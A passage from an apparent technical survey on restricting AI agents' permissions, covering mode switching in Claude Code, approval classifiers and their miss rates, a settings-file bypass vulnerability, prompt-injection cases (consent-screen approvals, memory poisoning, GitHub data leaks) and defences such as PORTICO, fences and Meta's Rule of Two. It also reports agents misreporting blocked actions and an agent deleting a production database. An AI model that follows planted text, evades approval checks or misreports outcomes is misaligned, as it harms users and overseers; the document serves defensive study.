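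These limits rely on the kernel, the proxy and the people who wrote the policy, not on the model, the harness or any tool's label. However, they restrict tampering but not reading, so the agent can still read most files and may be able to send their contents to a permitted site.

The operating system also has little information about what happens on other machines. When the hotel agent connects to a mail server, the connection is encrypted, so the kernel can't distinguish reading a message from sending one. It can only block the server entirely or allow the connection and leave the decision to another control. Operating-system limits are therefore the strongest method for local files and programs, while a restricted login is usually stronger for email, calendars and bank accounts. A browsing mode that covers both local files and online accounts needs both methods.

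### The price of enforcement

Davidovich and colleagues used Boundary-Bench to measure how much such limits reduce useful work. They ran 12 models, each with a fixed harness, on 89 command-line tasks, three times under each policy. Under the strictest policy, every model completed fewer tasks and cost more to run than it did with administrator rights and an open network.

The drop in success rate and the increase in cost varied widely between models. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest increase in cost, 16.0%, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. With only three trials per task, small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

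Seven of the tasks became impossible because they required something that the policy forbids. Without those seven, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points. The average results on the other 82 tasks were:

| Outcome | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strictest policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
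| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the loss came from taking away administrator rights. Adding the read-only folders, the network limits and a stricter lock on privileges added less than two points to the loss. The agents seldom gave up when they met a restriction. In two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues examined in detail, the typical cost of a run about tripled, almost always because the agent abandoned the blocked route and built what it needed in a permitted way. Models in Lim and Neo's sessions showed the same persistence when they got around a locked file, but when a limit holds, persistence mostly adds time and expense.

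Boundary-Bench measures how much the limits reduce agents' performance, not how secure they are, and its tasks involve building and changing software. An agent that only inspects things would probably lose less, because it has less need for administrator rights or new packages. A team can estimate the loss for its own work before running any agent by replaying known solutions under the policy. Davidovich and colleagues did this with each task's standard solution under the strictest policy and found that it still worked for 50 tasks. On those tasks, the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 solvable tasks where the standard solution failed, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

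## Who may switch an agent into an acting mode

Browsing mode's limits protect the user only while the agent stays in that mode. If an attacker's planted text can't change the user's calendar in browsing mode, the attacker may try to make the agent switch into acting mode. The rule for who may cause that switch therefore has to withstand attack too.

### The parts of a transition

A rule for switching an agent into acting mode has to specify who may request the switch, who decides, what the decider sees, and where the harness stores the current mode. When booking a hotel, for example, the agent might request acting mode once it has compared the offers. The user sees a plan with the dates and approves it, and the harness then changes the mode in its own memory, which the model can't write to.

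It is easy to store the mode insecurely. If it is only a line in the prompt, planted text can contradict it, as attackers did with "browsing: disable". If it is in a settings file, anything that can edit the file can change the mode.

The switch goes ahead only if the decider approves it based on the information it sees. If an attacker can't alter the decision method or the stored mode, planted text can affect the result only through that information. The four possible deciders differ mainly in how much of the information an attacker can write.

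| Decider | What it sees | How planted text could affect it | Other weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user | A prompt or a plan | Through anything the agent or a web page contributes to the prompt | Approves out of habit |
| A fixed rule | The current mode and the requested action | Not at all, unless an attacker can edit the rule | Can't judge cases that nobody foresaw |
| A second model | Whatever the harness selects for it | Indirectly, through the actions the agent proposes | Misses some dangers and blocks some harmless actions |
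| The agent itself | Its whole context | Directly | Misjudges what the user wants, even with no attacker |

An agent can safely switch modes on its own if the switch only removes rights, meaning *P(m′)* ⊆ *P(m)*. Multics had the same rule for programs that moved to a less privileged ring. If the new mode adds any right, someone or something else should decide. The hotel agent's switch to transacting mode therefore needs an outside decision, because it adds payment even though it removes access to the inbox.

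### Switching modes in Claude Code

Claude Code uses all four deciders. Anthropic's documentation from September 2026 and its account of auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, describe these rules:

| Switch | Who can cause it | What the rule helps prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any switch by a request in chat | Nobody | Text that imitates the user changing the mode |
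| From auto mode into planning | The user or the agent | Nothing, since the agent only loses rights |
| From planning into an acting mode | The user | The agent approving its own plan |
| Into bypass mode during a session | The user, if they enabled it at launch | A careless or manipulated switch partway through a task |
| Into auto or bypass mode through a project's settings file | Nobody | A stranger's code choosing how closely the user supervises it |

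The user changes the mode by pressing a key combination, using a menu or setting an option at launch. These controls act on the harness, while a chat message goes to the model. The model also reads files and web pages, so if it could change its own mode on request, text planted in one of those sources might also trigger the change. The November 2026 documentation no longer includes the sentence about chat requests, but it describes the same controls.

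A chat message can still permit an action that the classifier has blocked. According to Anthropic's November documentation, the message must specify both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't permit the agent to overwrite a code branch's history, because it doesn't specify the branch. The approval normally covers one action.

The agent can enter plan mode without approval because Anthropic lists this switch among the tools that can't modify anything. That is reasonable in auto mode, where planning stops edits and the classifier keeps checking commands. But plan mode isn't stricter than Manual mode about commands, since the user approves most of them in Manual mode and the classifier does so by default in plan mode.

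When the agent presents its plan, the user can approve it and continue in auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or ask for more planning. If the user launched Claude Code with bypass mode enabled, the first option switches to bypass mode instead. All the approvals are too broad because they start a whole mode and don't limit the agent to the steps in the plan. A user who approves one calendar entry may give the agent permission to edit the entire calendar. A stricter harness would turn the plan into a list of permitted calls, although an attacker may have influenced the plan too.

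A planning agent could bypass the user's approval if it could start a helper with permission to edit. Anthropic prevents this by making helpers inherit plan mode, even if their own configuration specifies a less restrictive mode.

### Raising permissions through a settings file

A coding project can include a settings file for the agent, so anyone who downloads a stranger's project may also download settings that the stranger chose.

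According to *CVE-2026-33068 Detail* (2026), NIST's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Claude Code versions before 2.1.53 read the permission mode from the project's file before deciding whether to ask if the user trusted the project. A malicious project could select bypass mode in that file, which made Claude Code skip the question without telling the user.

Claude Code now ignores a project's file if it selects auto or bypass mode, but a project can still select the mode that accepts file edits without asking. The documented rules also imply a smaller gap that could let a project move a user who prefers Manual mode into auto mode. If a project selects auto mode, a terminal session uses the built-in default instead of the mode in the user's personal settings, and by September 2026 that default was itself auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This would not affect a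 user who set the mode with a launch option, which takes precedence.

An agent might also edit the settings itself, either by following planted instructions or to get around a restriction. Claude Code treats its own settings folder as a protected path. In Manual mode it prompts the user before a write there, and in auto mode it sends the write to the classifier, even if the user has a general rule that allows such edits. The prompt can include an option to allow all further edits to the folder for the session, so one click could remove the protection.

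The classifier's instructions also cover less obvious routes. It should block the agent from typing into Claude Code's own terminal window, where the agent could press keys meant for the user, and from launching another agent without approval checks. These restrictions are weaker than a fixed rule because the classifier has to recognise each attempt. For settings files, a user can start Claude Code in a restricted session, where the classifier cannot approve writes to protected paths.

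### Races and forgotten limits

A mode can change while the harness is still checking an action. For example, the user may notice something odd and switch from auto mode to Manual mode before the classifier has finished checking a command. If the harness then accepted the classifier's verdict, it would run the command without the user's approval, which Manual mode requires. Claude Code discards the verdict if the new mode would not have used the classifier, and asks the user instead.

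This is the same kind of race between check and use that Dean and Hu examined in Unix. An agent's harness should check each call against the mode in force just before the call runs, not the mode in force when the model requested it.

Limits that the user states in conversation can disappear without the user noticing. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push" or asks it to wait for a review, its classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit. The agent can't lift it by deciding that the user's condition has been met. But Claude Code doesn't store the limit as a rule. The classifier rereads the conversation before each decision, so the limit can be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation to save space.

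An agent booking a hotel might follow the instruction "don't email anyone until I've seen the dates" for the first hour and then stop following it, even though no attacker interfered and the user didn't decide to lift the limit. A harness can avoid this by storing such limits outside the agent's context. In Claude Code, the user has to write a deny rule to do this.

### Mode errors

Even when the switch is well protected, users can make mistakes if they don't know which mode the agent is in. The psychologist Donald Norman wrote about such mistakes in computer software in the early 1980s. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines a mode error as an action that would be appropriate in one mode but happens while the device is in another. This can happen only when the user has lost track of the mode and the system treats the same input differently in different modes.

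Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how pilots used airliners' automated flight management systems. Their report for NASA includes a paper called "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" Automated aircraft seem to have led to new kinds of mode error, partly because designers added modes without helping pilots keep track of them.

In Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab during planning normally leaves plan mode without approving the plan. If the approval prompt is open, however, the same keys approve it, so a user who wants to stop the agent could start it instead. The November documentation therefore tells users to press Escape first. Shift+Tab also cycles through the modes, and if the user has enabled both auto and bypass mode, the cycle passes through bypass on the way to auto.

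The display can mislead people too. Before version 2.1.202, Claude's website and mobile app could show the wrong mode for a session running on the user's own computer. Claude Code still asked for approval according to the real mode, but someone who thought the agent was planning might have given it an instruction they would not have given an agent that could edit files. As of September 2026, the remote display still didn't show when a session had entered bypass mode.

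A safer interface would use one control to reduce permissions and a different one to increase them, so that a mistaken key press could only make the agent more limited.

### How carefully people approve

People are a natural choice to decide when an agent may act because they know what they want. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is a problem only if people fail to notice the harmful ones.

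Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed each tester a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that it had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total blocked to just 943. The testers had none of their own code at stake, which probably made them less careful, and the result favours Anthropic's own product, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

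Code reviewers show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, and the agents' changes did not become smaller. Some reviewers may still have learned that the agents deserved more trust.

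*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a system that asks for approval more often can be less safe, because each question uses up some of the reviewer's attention. This favours asking at transitions between modes instead of before every action. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would catch more attacks.

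Users could also write the rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned people to approve individual actions, use an automatic mode, or write a policy. In the first 94 usable submissions, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approval did, and 19 points less than the automatic mode. Only 16 of those participants wrote policies, so the size of the difference is uncertain. How well people supervise an agent also depends on the setting. People who approved individual actions in this study let through 40% of the overreach, compared with 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

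### What the prompt shows

Users sometimes approve actions they shouldn't because the approval prompts are poorly designed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. For instance, a command that runs an installation script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

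Repeated approval is also poor evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that users may approve out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as permission to stop asking.

A prompt could show an action's effects instead of its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only those files. In another, the project's own configuration makes the identical command delete the source code and its history. Their system, Caper, handles each command as follows:

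1. The harness saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox and runs the command there with the network switched off.
2. It records the effects, such as changed files, attempted connections and reads of passwords, and reduces the record to a short report.
3. A second model compares the report with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the harness keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

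On a benchmark of 682 tasks, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems. On another set of tasks, in which harmless-looking commands ran harmful tools, the rates were 7.8% for Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% for the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with harmless tools. Each system attempted each task once.

The method only works for effects that the harness can undo. The harness could try out an edit to a local calendar file, but it can't take back an invitation once it's sent. For actions it can't undo, the prompt should at least state the exact recipient and contents, taken from the call the harness will run rather than from the agent's description of it.

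### A second model as approver

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the classifier in March to replace routine permission prompts. By November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, so a second model now makes many of the decisions that users once made.

As first described, the classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast check that errs towards blocking. If an action fails this check, the same model reasons through the case before making a final decision. File reads and most edits inside the project skip both stages.

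The harness gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations, because an agent could argue that a dangerous action was safe or that the user had already agreed to it. It also leaves out tool results, where planted text usually arrives. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier never receives the file. It receives only the tool call to send the passwords, which the user did not ask for.

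Because of this protection, when the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the job's name came from a real search or the agent made it up. The protection is also only partial, because an agent hijacked by planted text still writes the tool calls. Anthropic tested a version that included the explanations and results, and it was worse at catching overeager actions. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested.

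Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as having the user's consent. For example, asking the agent to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise it to overwrite the branch's history.

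In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. It missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of all state-changing actions never reached auto mode's classifier because they were edits to project files, which agents often used when the expected command wasn't available. Of the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so these rates don't describe normal use, but the results show that a harness has to check every way an agent can produce the same effect.

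Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking it, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate in bypass mode was 0.09%, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the classifier added. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) contradicted the 0% result with an independent test that reached success rates of 60% to 80% in small samples.

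### When the agent clicks "approve"

Browser agents can make decisions that a website meant for the user. Many services show a consent screen to the account holder before giving an outside application access to the account, but an agent in a signed-in browser can click the consent button too. The harness may register only an ordinary click, even though it gives the application lasting access.

In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested this in June 2026 with agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and text planted on the page presented approving an outside application as a routine step of the task. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish any setup tasks in a guide, and the planted text gave an outside address to receive the account's billing events.

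With no defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs, 53 with the consent screen and 20 with the billing address. When harmless text replaced the planted text, they did not attempt it in any of 92 runs. It made no difference when the consent screen asked the reader to review the details first.

One of the two countermeasures Hossen then tried was an instruction saying that only the user's task could authorise an approval and that page text was untrusted. In 7 of 10 runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved access that the user had not requested, and it failed to complete one of ten approvals that the user had requested. When the pages had more obvious labels, such as a mark saying the planted text was untrusted, the attack succeeded in only 1 of 10 runs with the same instruction. A test on clearly labelled pages can therefore make an instruction look much more effective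 than it is.

The other countermeasure was a fixed rule at the service. Before the agent starts, the service receives the set *E* of approvals that the user's task names. Each approval specifies the application, the account and the extent of the access. The service accepts a request *t* only if

*t* ∈ *E*.

For a request to summarise a page, *E* is empty. The agents still tried to complete the unauthorised action in all 70 attack runs with this rule, and the service rejected every attempt. The service accepted the action in all 73 runs where the user's task named it.

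The exact details of the user's authorisation matter. In one test, the user authorised access to one account, but the page requested access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account in all five runs, and the service rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight runs and did not submit the request.

Blocking the agent didn't always end the attack. In 49 of the 53 consent-screen runs that the service blocked, the agent's final answer told the user to approve the access as a next step. In two others, it wrongly said the access had been approved. A user who trusts the agent's answer might then click the button themselves, and the rule would not apply. The harness should therefore show the service's refusal directly to the user instead of leaving the agent to report it.

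The 100% success rate applies to two models and to planted text that was direct and clearly visible. In smaller tests on the labelled pages, the older GPT-5.4 approved access in 4 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 when the text was less direct and prominent. The test service received the correct set *E* automatically. A real service would need to identify when an agent is using the session and get *E* through a channel that web pages can't influence. Someone or something would also have to work out *E* from an ordinary request. If a user tells an agent to finish whatever setup a guide describes, *E* is empty, and the service will reject even a legitimate address until the user repeats the request and names that address.

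## How permissions are taken away again

Once a user or a rule has allowed an agent to act, that permission has to end at some point. A harness can withdraw it when the agent finishes the step that needed it. It can also withdraw it as soon as the agent reads something a stranger could have written, because untrusted text makes the permission dangerous.

### When the step is finished

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a reference monitor that removes a coding agent's permissions once they have served their purpose. A contract written before the task starts lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each permission granted later, and what it may never do.

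In the main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to a second file, which handles serialization (converting data for storage or sending). At first it can use only the first file and its tests. The second file then goes through five stages:

1. **Request:** The agent asks for access to the serialization file. A request can only select a rule that is already in the contract, so the agent can't get access to the project's packaging notes, which the contract forbids.
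2. **Grant:** PORTICO creates handles, which are references that work only for this task, this file, one kind of access and one period. They appear among the agent's options at its next step.
3. **Use:** The agent reads and edits the file through the handles, and PORTICO checks the handle at each call.
4. **Closure:** PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, the grant ends and the handles disappear from the agent's options.
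5. **Rejection:** If the agent tries an old handle again, PORTICO refuses the call before it has any effect.

A call *a* may run in state *s* only if

global(*a*) ∧ phase(*a*, *s*) ∧ (initial(*a*) ∨ live(*a*, *s*)).

The call must not break any of the contract's permanent prohibitions, and it must suit the current phase of the task. The agent must also have had the permission from the start or hold a handle for it that is still live.

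PORTICO ends or extends a grant only in response to a trusted event, such as a test it ran itself, a change of phase in the surrounding workflow, or a decision by an authenticated user. The model's own statement that it has finished doesn't count. Reopening a closed grant requires a new trusted event. In the hotel booking, a confirmation from the calendar service could end the permission to create a calendar event, but a sentence on a hotel's page could not.

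Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after its permission should have ended. PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed them all. Both completed every task. In six prepared sequences of calls, each ending with a forbidden write through an old handle, PORTICO blocked all six writes and the other version allowed them all. The results were the same in six cases where a live model received planted text telling it to reuse an old permission.

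These tests mainly confirm that PORTICO works as designed, since a system that never revokes permissions will let an agent reuse them. They are too small and too scripted to show how often old permissions cause harm. The more useful finding is that agents completed fewer tasks when PORTICO revoked permissions. On a set of bounded coding tasks, agents completed 21% with only their initial permissions, 87% with PORTICO's temporary grants, and 97% with a fixed list of permissions that stayed open throughout. In 42 further runs on real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31 and the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts had ended a permission too early or provided no way to renew it, and some models didn't request a new one.

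It is less clear whether hiding expired options from the model helps. In one small test, agents made 84 forbidden attempts in 20 runs when they saw a broader list of options, and 67 when they saw PORTICO's shorter list, with the same checks in place. In another, they made 48 with the shorter list and 39 with the broader one. In both tests, the protection came from the checks, which blocked every forbidden attempt.

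PORTICO relies on the contract, on a catalogue that correctly describes what each tool call does, and on every call passing through the monitor. The tested version handles one request at a time, so a harness that runs calls in parallel would have to guard against changes between when a call is checked and when it runs. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write.

Revoking a permission also leaves any planted text in the context, where it can affect how the agent uses the permissions it still has. Preventing this requires withdrawing permissions as soon as the agent reads something untrusted.

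### The low-water-mark rule

Biba's 1977 work on protecting military data from tampering includes a rule of this kind. Every program and file has an integrity level, and a program's level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read. If a program *s* reads a file *o*, its new level is

*i′*(*s*) = min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*)),

and from then on it may change only files at or below that level. The Multics rule for pointers reduced a program's rights for a single access, whereas the low-water-mark rule reduces them for the rest of the program's run. A program can therefore lock itself out of files it needs by reading the wrong thing, and only a restart will help.

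*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) applied the rule to Linux with two levels. System programs and their settings are high, while the network, downloads and ordinary users' files are low. When a high-level program reads anything low, LOMAC demotes the program and never promotes it again. A demoted program can't change high-level files, even if it runs as root.

LOMAC can't detect whether low-integrity data has corrupted a program, so it demotes every program that reads such data. This rule is well suited to defending against prompt injection, because a harness can't reliably detect whether a model has started to follow planted text.

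Some programs can't work under the rule. One fetches a computer's network settings from a remote server and writes them into a system file, which LOMAC is designed to prevent. Fraser put this program, the system's logging program and its remote login server on a short list of trusted programs that LOMAC never demotes. If an attacker took over one of these while it was running at the high level, LOMAC would not protect the system from it.

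For most other programs, the rule seems to have caused little trouble. Fraser once reinstalled LOMAC on a colleague's computer and forgot to tell him. The colleague, who used the machine only lightly, didn't notice for 11 days. Agents are more like the exceptions on Fraser's list, because people often want them to read something from outside and then act on it.

### Fencing an agent's tools

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) applies a similar rule to agents that follow a fixed plan. A trusted planner writes the plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. The model then carries out steps such as summarising an email, but planted text may lead it to request extra calls.

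A monitor keeps a set *C* of the tools that the agent may use and allows a call to tool *t* only if *t* ∈ *C*. When the agent reads untrusted content, the monitor removes a fixed set of tools *R*:

*C′* = *C* \ *R*.

Dongol calls this a fence. In the example without a fence, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, although this task doesn't require it. The email comes from an attacker and contains planted text that gets the model to request a web address containing the account number. The monitor allows the request because *R* is empty, and the attacker receives the number. In the example with a fence, *R* contains the fetching tool, so the monitor removes that tool when the agent reads the email. When the model makes the same request, the monitor refuses it, and Alice still gets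 her summary.

Dongol needed a weaker standard than the strict no-disclosure rule, *o*(*x*) = *o*(*x′*), to state precisely what the fence achieves. The strict rule would forbid an assistant to send its user's free dates to people who ask for a meeting, even if the user wants it to. The weaker standard, relative security, compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text.

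Let *o*(*x*, *u*) be what the attacker observes from the real agent when the private data is *x* and the attacker's own text is *u*, and let *o*ᵣ(*x*, *u*) be the same for the reference agent. The real agent is relatively secure if, for any two sets of private data *x* and *x′*,

*o*(*x*, *u*) ≠ *o*(*x′*, *u*) for some *u* ⇒ *o*ᵣ(*x*, *v*) ≠ *o*ᵣ(*x′*, *v*) for some *v*.

Under this definition, an injection may let the attacker tell two secrets apart only if some input without an injection would also have done so. Suppose planted text makes the assistant send Alice's calendar to the attacker. The definition allows this, because an honest meeting request would also have revealed it. If the planted text also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the definition rules that out, because no meeting request would reveal the code.

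The definition depends on which secrets an attacker can tell apart, not on how much the attacker learns at once. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a secret number and learn only whether the guess is right, but an injection makes the agent reveal the number. The definition still allows this, because for any two numbers there is a guess that would tell them apart. Dongol also gives a stricter version that rules out this case, and the fence meets that version.

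The main theorem covers a fence that removes every tool an injection could call, does so at the first untrusted read, and never gives those tools back. Every plan is then relatively secure, whatever the attacker writes and however readily the model obeys. Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies proofs, checked the result. This is a much stronger kind of evidence than a low attack success rate, but it depends on several conditions:

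- Each injection causes a single tool call, and the model doesn't look at a secret to decide when to obey.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals.
- No tool gives a reply that depends on the request, as a search engine does.
- The plan is fixed in advance. This excludes the ordinary agent loop of Codex and Claude Code, in which the model chooses every call.

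The theorem also covers only leaks. Removing the payment tool stops planted text from triggering a payment in any kind of agent, but the proof doesn't address that kind of harm.

The restriction has to be in place by the time the agent first reads untrusted content. Dongol tried plans that lock the email-sending tool at different points. When the lock came after the agent had read the email, planted text could get the agent to use the tool before it was locked. This could leak private data even if the lock came before the agent looked up a new secret, because the agent's memory might already hold some.

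### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler guideline for developers. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and has the user's private information. Meta requires a person to confirm every reservation or deposit. The assistant also may not open web addresses it put together itself, which prevents it from hiding private data in them.

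Meta allows an agent to exchange one property for another during a session. For example, it can do research on the open web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. Any planted text from the web is still in the context after this switch, so the switch is safe only if the agent also can't change anything important in those systems. Meta's short example leaves out this condition.

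Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but pointed out that two properties can be enough for harm. Meta's original diagram marked combining untrusted input with the ability to change things as "safe", but an agent with no private data can still do damage if planted text controls what it changes. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to include any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to such systems could change only things like the contents of a sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

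This reply makes the rule more defensible but harder to apply, because the developer has to decide which systems matter. The other pairs can cause harm too. Replit's agent had access to a live database and permission to change it, and it deleted the data with no attacker involved. An agent that reads hotel pages and the user's email but can't act may still recommend a dishonest hotel. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent mistakes or misinformation, and that people may confirm an action without thinking. Willison still considered the rule the best practical advice available.

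### Waiting for a detected attack

A harness could remove an agent's permissions only after it detects an attack. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into five tiers: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. When the harness confirms an attack, it restores an earlier saved state and removes the highest tier still available. After several safe actions in a row, such as five, it gives one tier back.

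The harness looks for attacks using fixed rules, lists of known phrases and other models that judge suspicious text and actions. Lin and colleagues tested it with three agent designs, using the model DeepSeek-V3.2 in two modes. Average attack success rates ranged from 39.4% to 61.6% without protection, and from 20.2% to 38.0% with the full system. That is a substantial improvement, but at least a fifth of the attacks still succeeded. The test also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from lowering permissions, since the system has several other defences.

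The main weakness is that the agent keeps its permissions when the detector misses an attack, and attackers can design text to evade detection. In a chart Willison reproduces from Nasr and colleagues' study, automated adaptive attacks succeeded 71% to 94% of the time against four detectors.

The response to a detected attack may also be too mild. The first reduction removes only destructive tools, so the agent keeps its network access and can still leak an inbox. If planted text remains in the context, it could also affect what the agent does once the harness restores the destructive tools.

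By contrast, a harness can record that an agent has opened a web page without evaluating the page's content. The designer still has to specify which sources are untrusted, and wrongly trusting a source has the same effect as missing an attack. A detector is useful as an additional trigger, for example when hostile text appears in a source the designer trusted.

### The hotel booking after one web page

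A strict fence would stop the hotel agent from editing the calendar or paying as soon as it had opened one hotel's page. The fence might also stop it from opening a second page, because a web request can carry private data. To let the agent compare hotels, the harness could fix a list of permitted addresses before the agent reads anything. As with OpenAI's list of public pages, this would still leak a little information, because planted text can make the agent's choice of page depend on a secret.

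The fence has a similar drawback in Dongol's model of a reported attack on agents connected to GitHub. The user asked an agent to look at the open issues in a public project. One issue contained planted text, and the agent published private data in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project. A fence that removes the tool for opening pull requests blocks this attack, but an agent that is supposed to fix the issues may need that tool.

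Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the same tools. Even a monitor that refuses every call would meet this standard. Designers therefore have to measure completed tasks separately, as AgentDojo does.

Capsicum never gives a process its old rights back, but the user who wants a room needs someone or something to restore the agent's. The main options are:

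| Method | In the hotel booking | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh context | A new session receives the request and the chosen hotel, dates and price | Those details, or a saved memory, may carry planted text |
| Human approval | The user approves one payment of $380 to one hotel | The user approves without reading |
| Trusted check of the data | Ordinary code accepts only a known hotel, valid dates and a price up to $400 | The details are valid but the hotel is a poor choice |

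Two of Dongol's examples show why a fresh context matters. In both, an agent repeatedly reads a confidential daily report and then an email from outside. In the unsafe version, each new report restores the tool for sending messages while the previous day's email is still in the context, and planted text in that email can then make the agent send out the new report. In the safe version, the agent gets the tool back only when it starts a session with an empty context. The proof for this version assumes that the model eventually stops following planted text.

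Emptying the context isn't enough if the agent has saved planted instructions to long-term memory. In the SpAIware attack on ChatGPT, planted text got the model to save an instruction that was loaded into later conversations. The instruction made ChatGPT leak the user's messages by putting them in image addresses. Dongol's remedy is to treat loading the memory as another untrusted read, so that the agent loses the same tools as it would after reading a web page.

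Human approval can safely restore a permission without clearing the context, but only if it covers an exact call. Suppose Alice approves a reply to an email, and the monitor then allows one message with any contents. Planted text can make the agent use that permission first to send out her private data. The monitor then blocks her own reply because the permission has been used. A limit of one payment has the same weakness, since the attacker's payment could be the one that goes through.

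If the monitor compares the whole call with the one Alice approved, planted text can only trigger the message she wanted to send. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether a secret matches that message, which is a much smaller leak. But exact approval doesn't make people read more carefully, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command they could see in full.

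A trusted check is meant to make the data safe instead. Dongol proves that any plan is relatively secure, with any monitor, if the cleaned data never contains anything the model would treat as an instruction. Few checks can guarantee this for ordinary prose, but it is more realistic for values in a fixed format, such as a date or a price. If another model cleans the data by judging the text, the design again depends on a detector.

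LOMAC has an older version of this idea, a trusted program that copies low-level files to the high level. Fraser expected administrators to check the files by hand first. For a hotel booking, ordinary code could look up the hotel's number in a booking company's records and compare the dates with the user's request.

The hotel booking could combine all three methods. Ordinary code would extract the hotel, dates and price in fixed formats, and the user would approve that exact payment. The model would then have nothing left to decide, so the harness could make the payment itself. For the calendar entry, a fresh session could receive the checked dates and a handle that expires when the calendar service confirms the event. If the user then wanted to compare more hotels, the agent could return to browsing without permission to pay or to change the calendar.

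## Separate contexts and what passes between them

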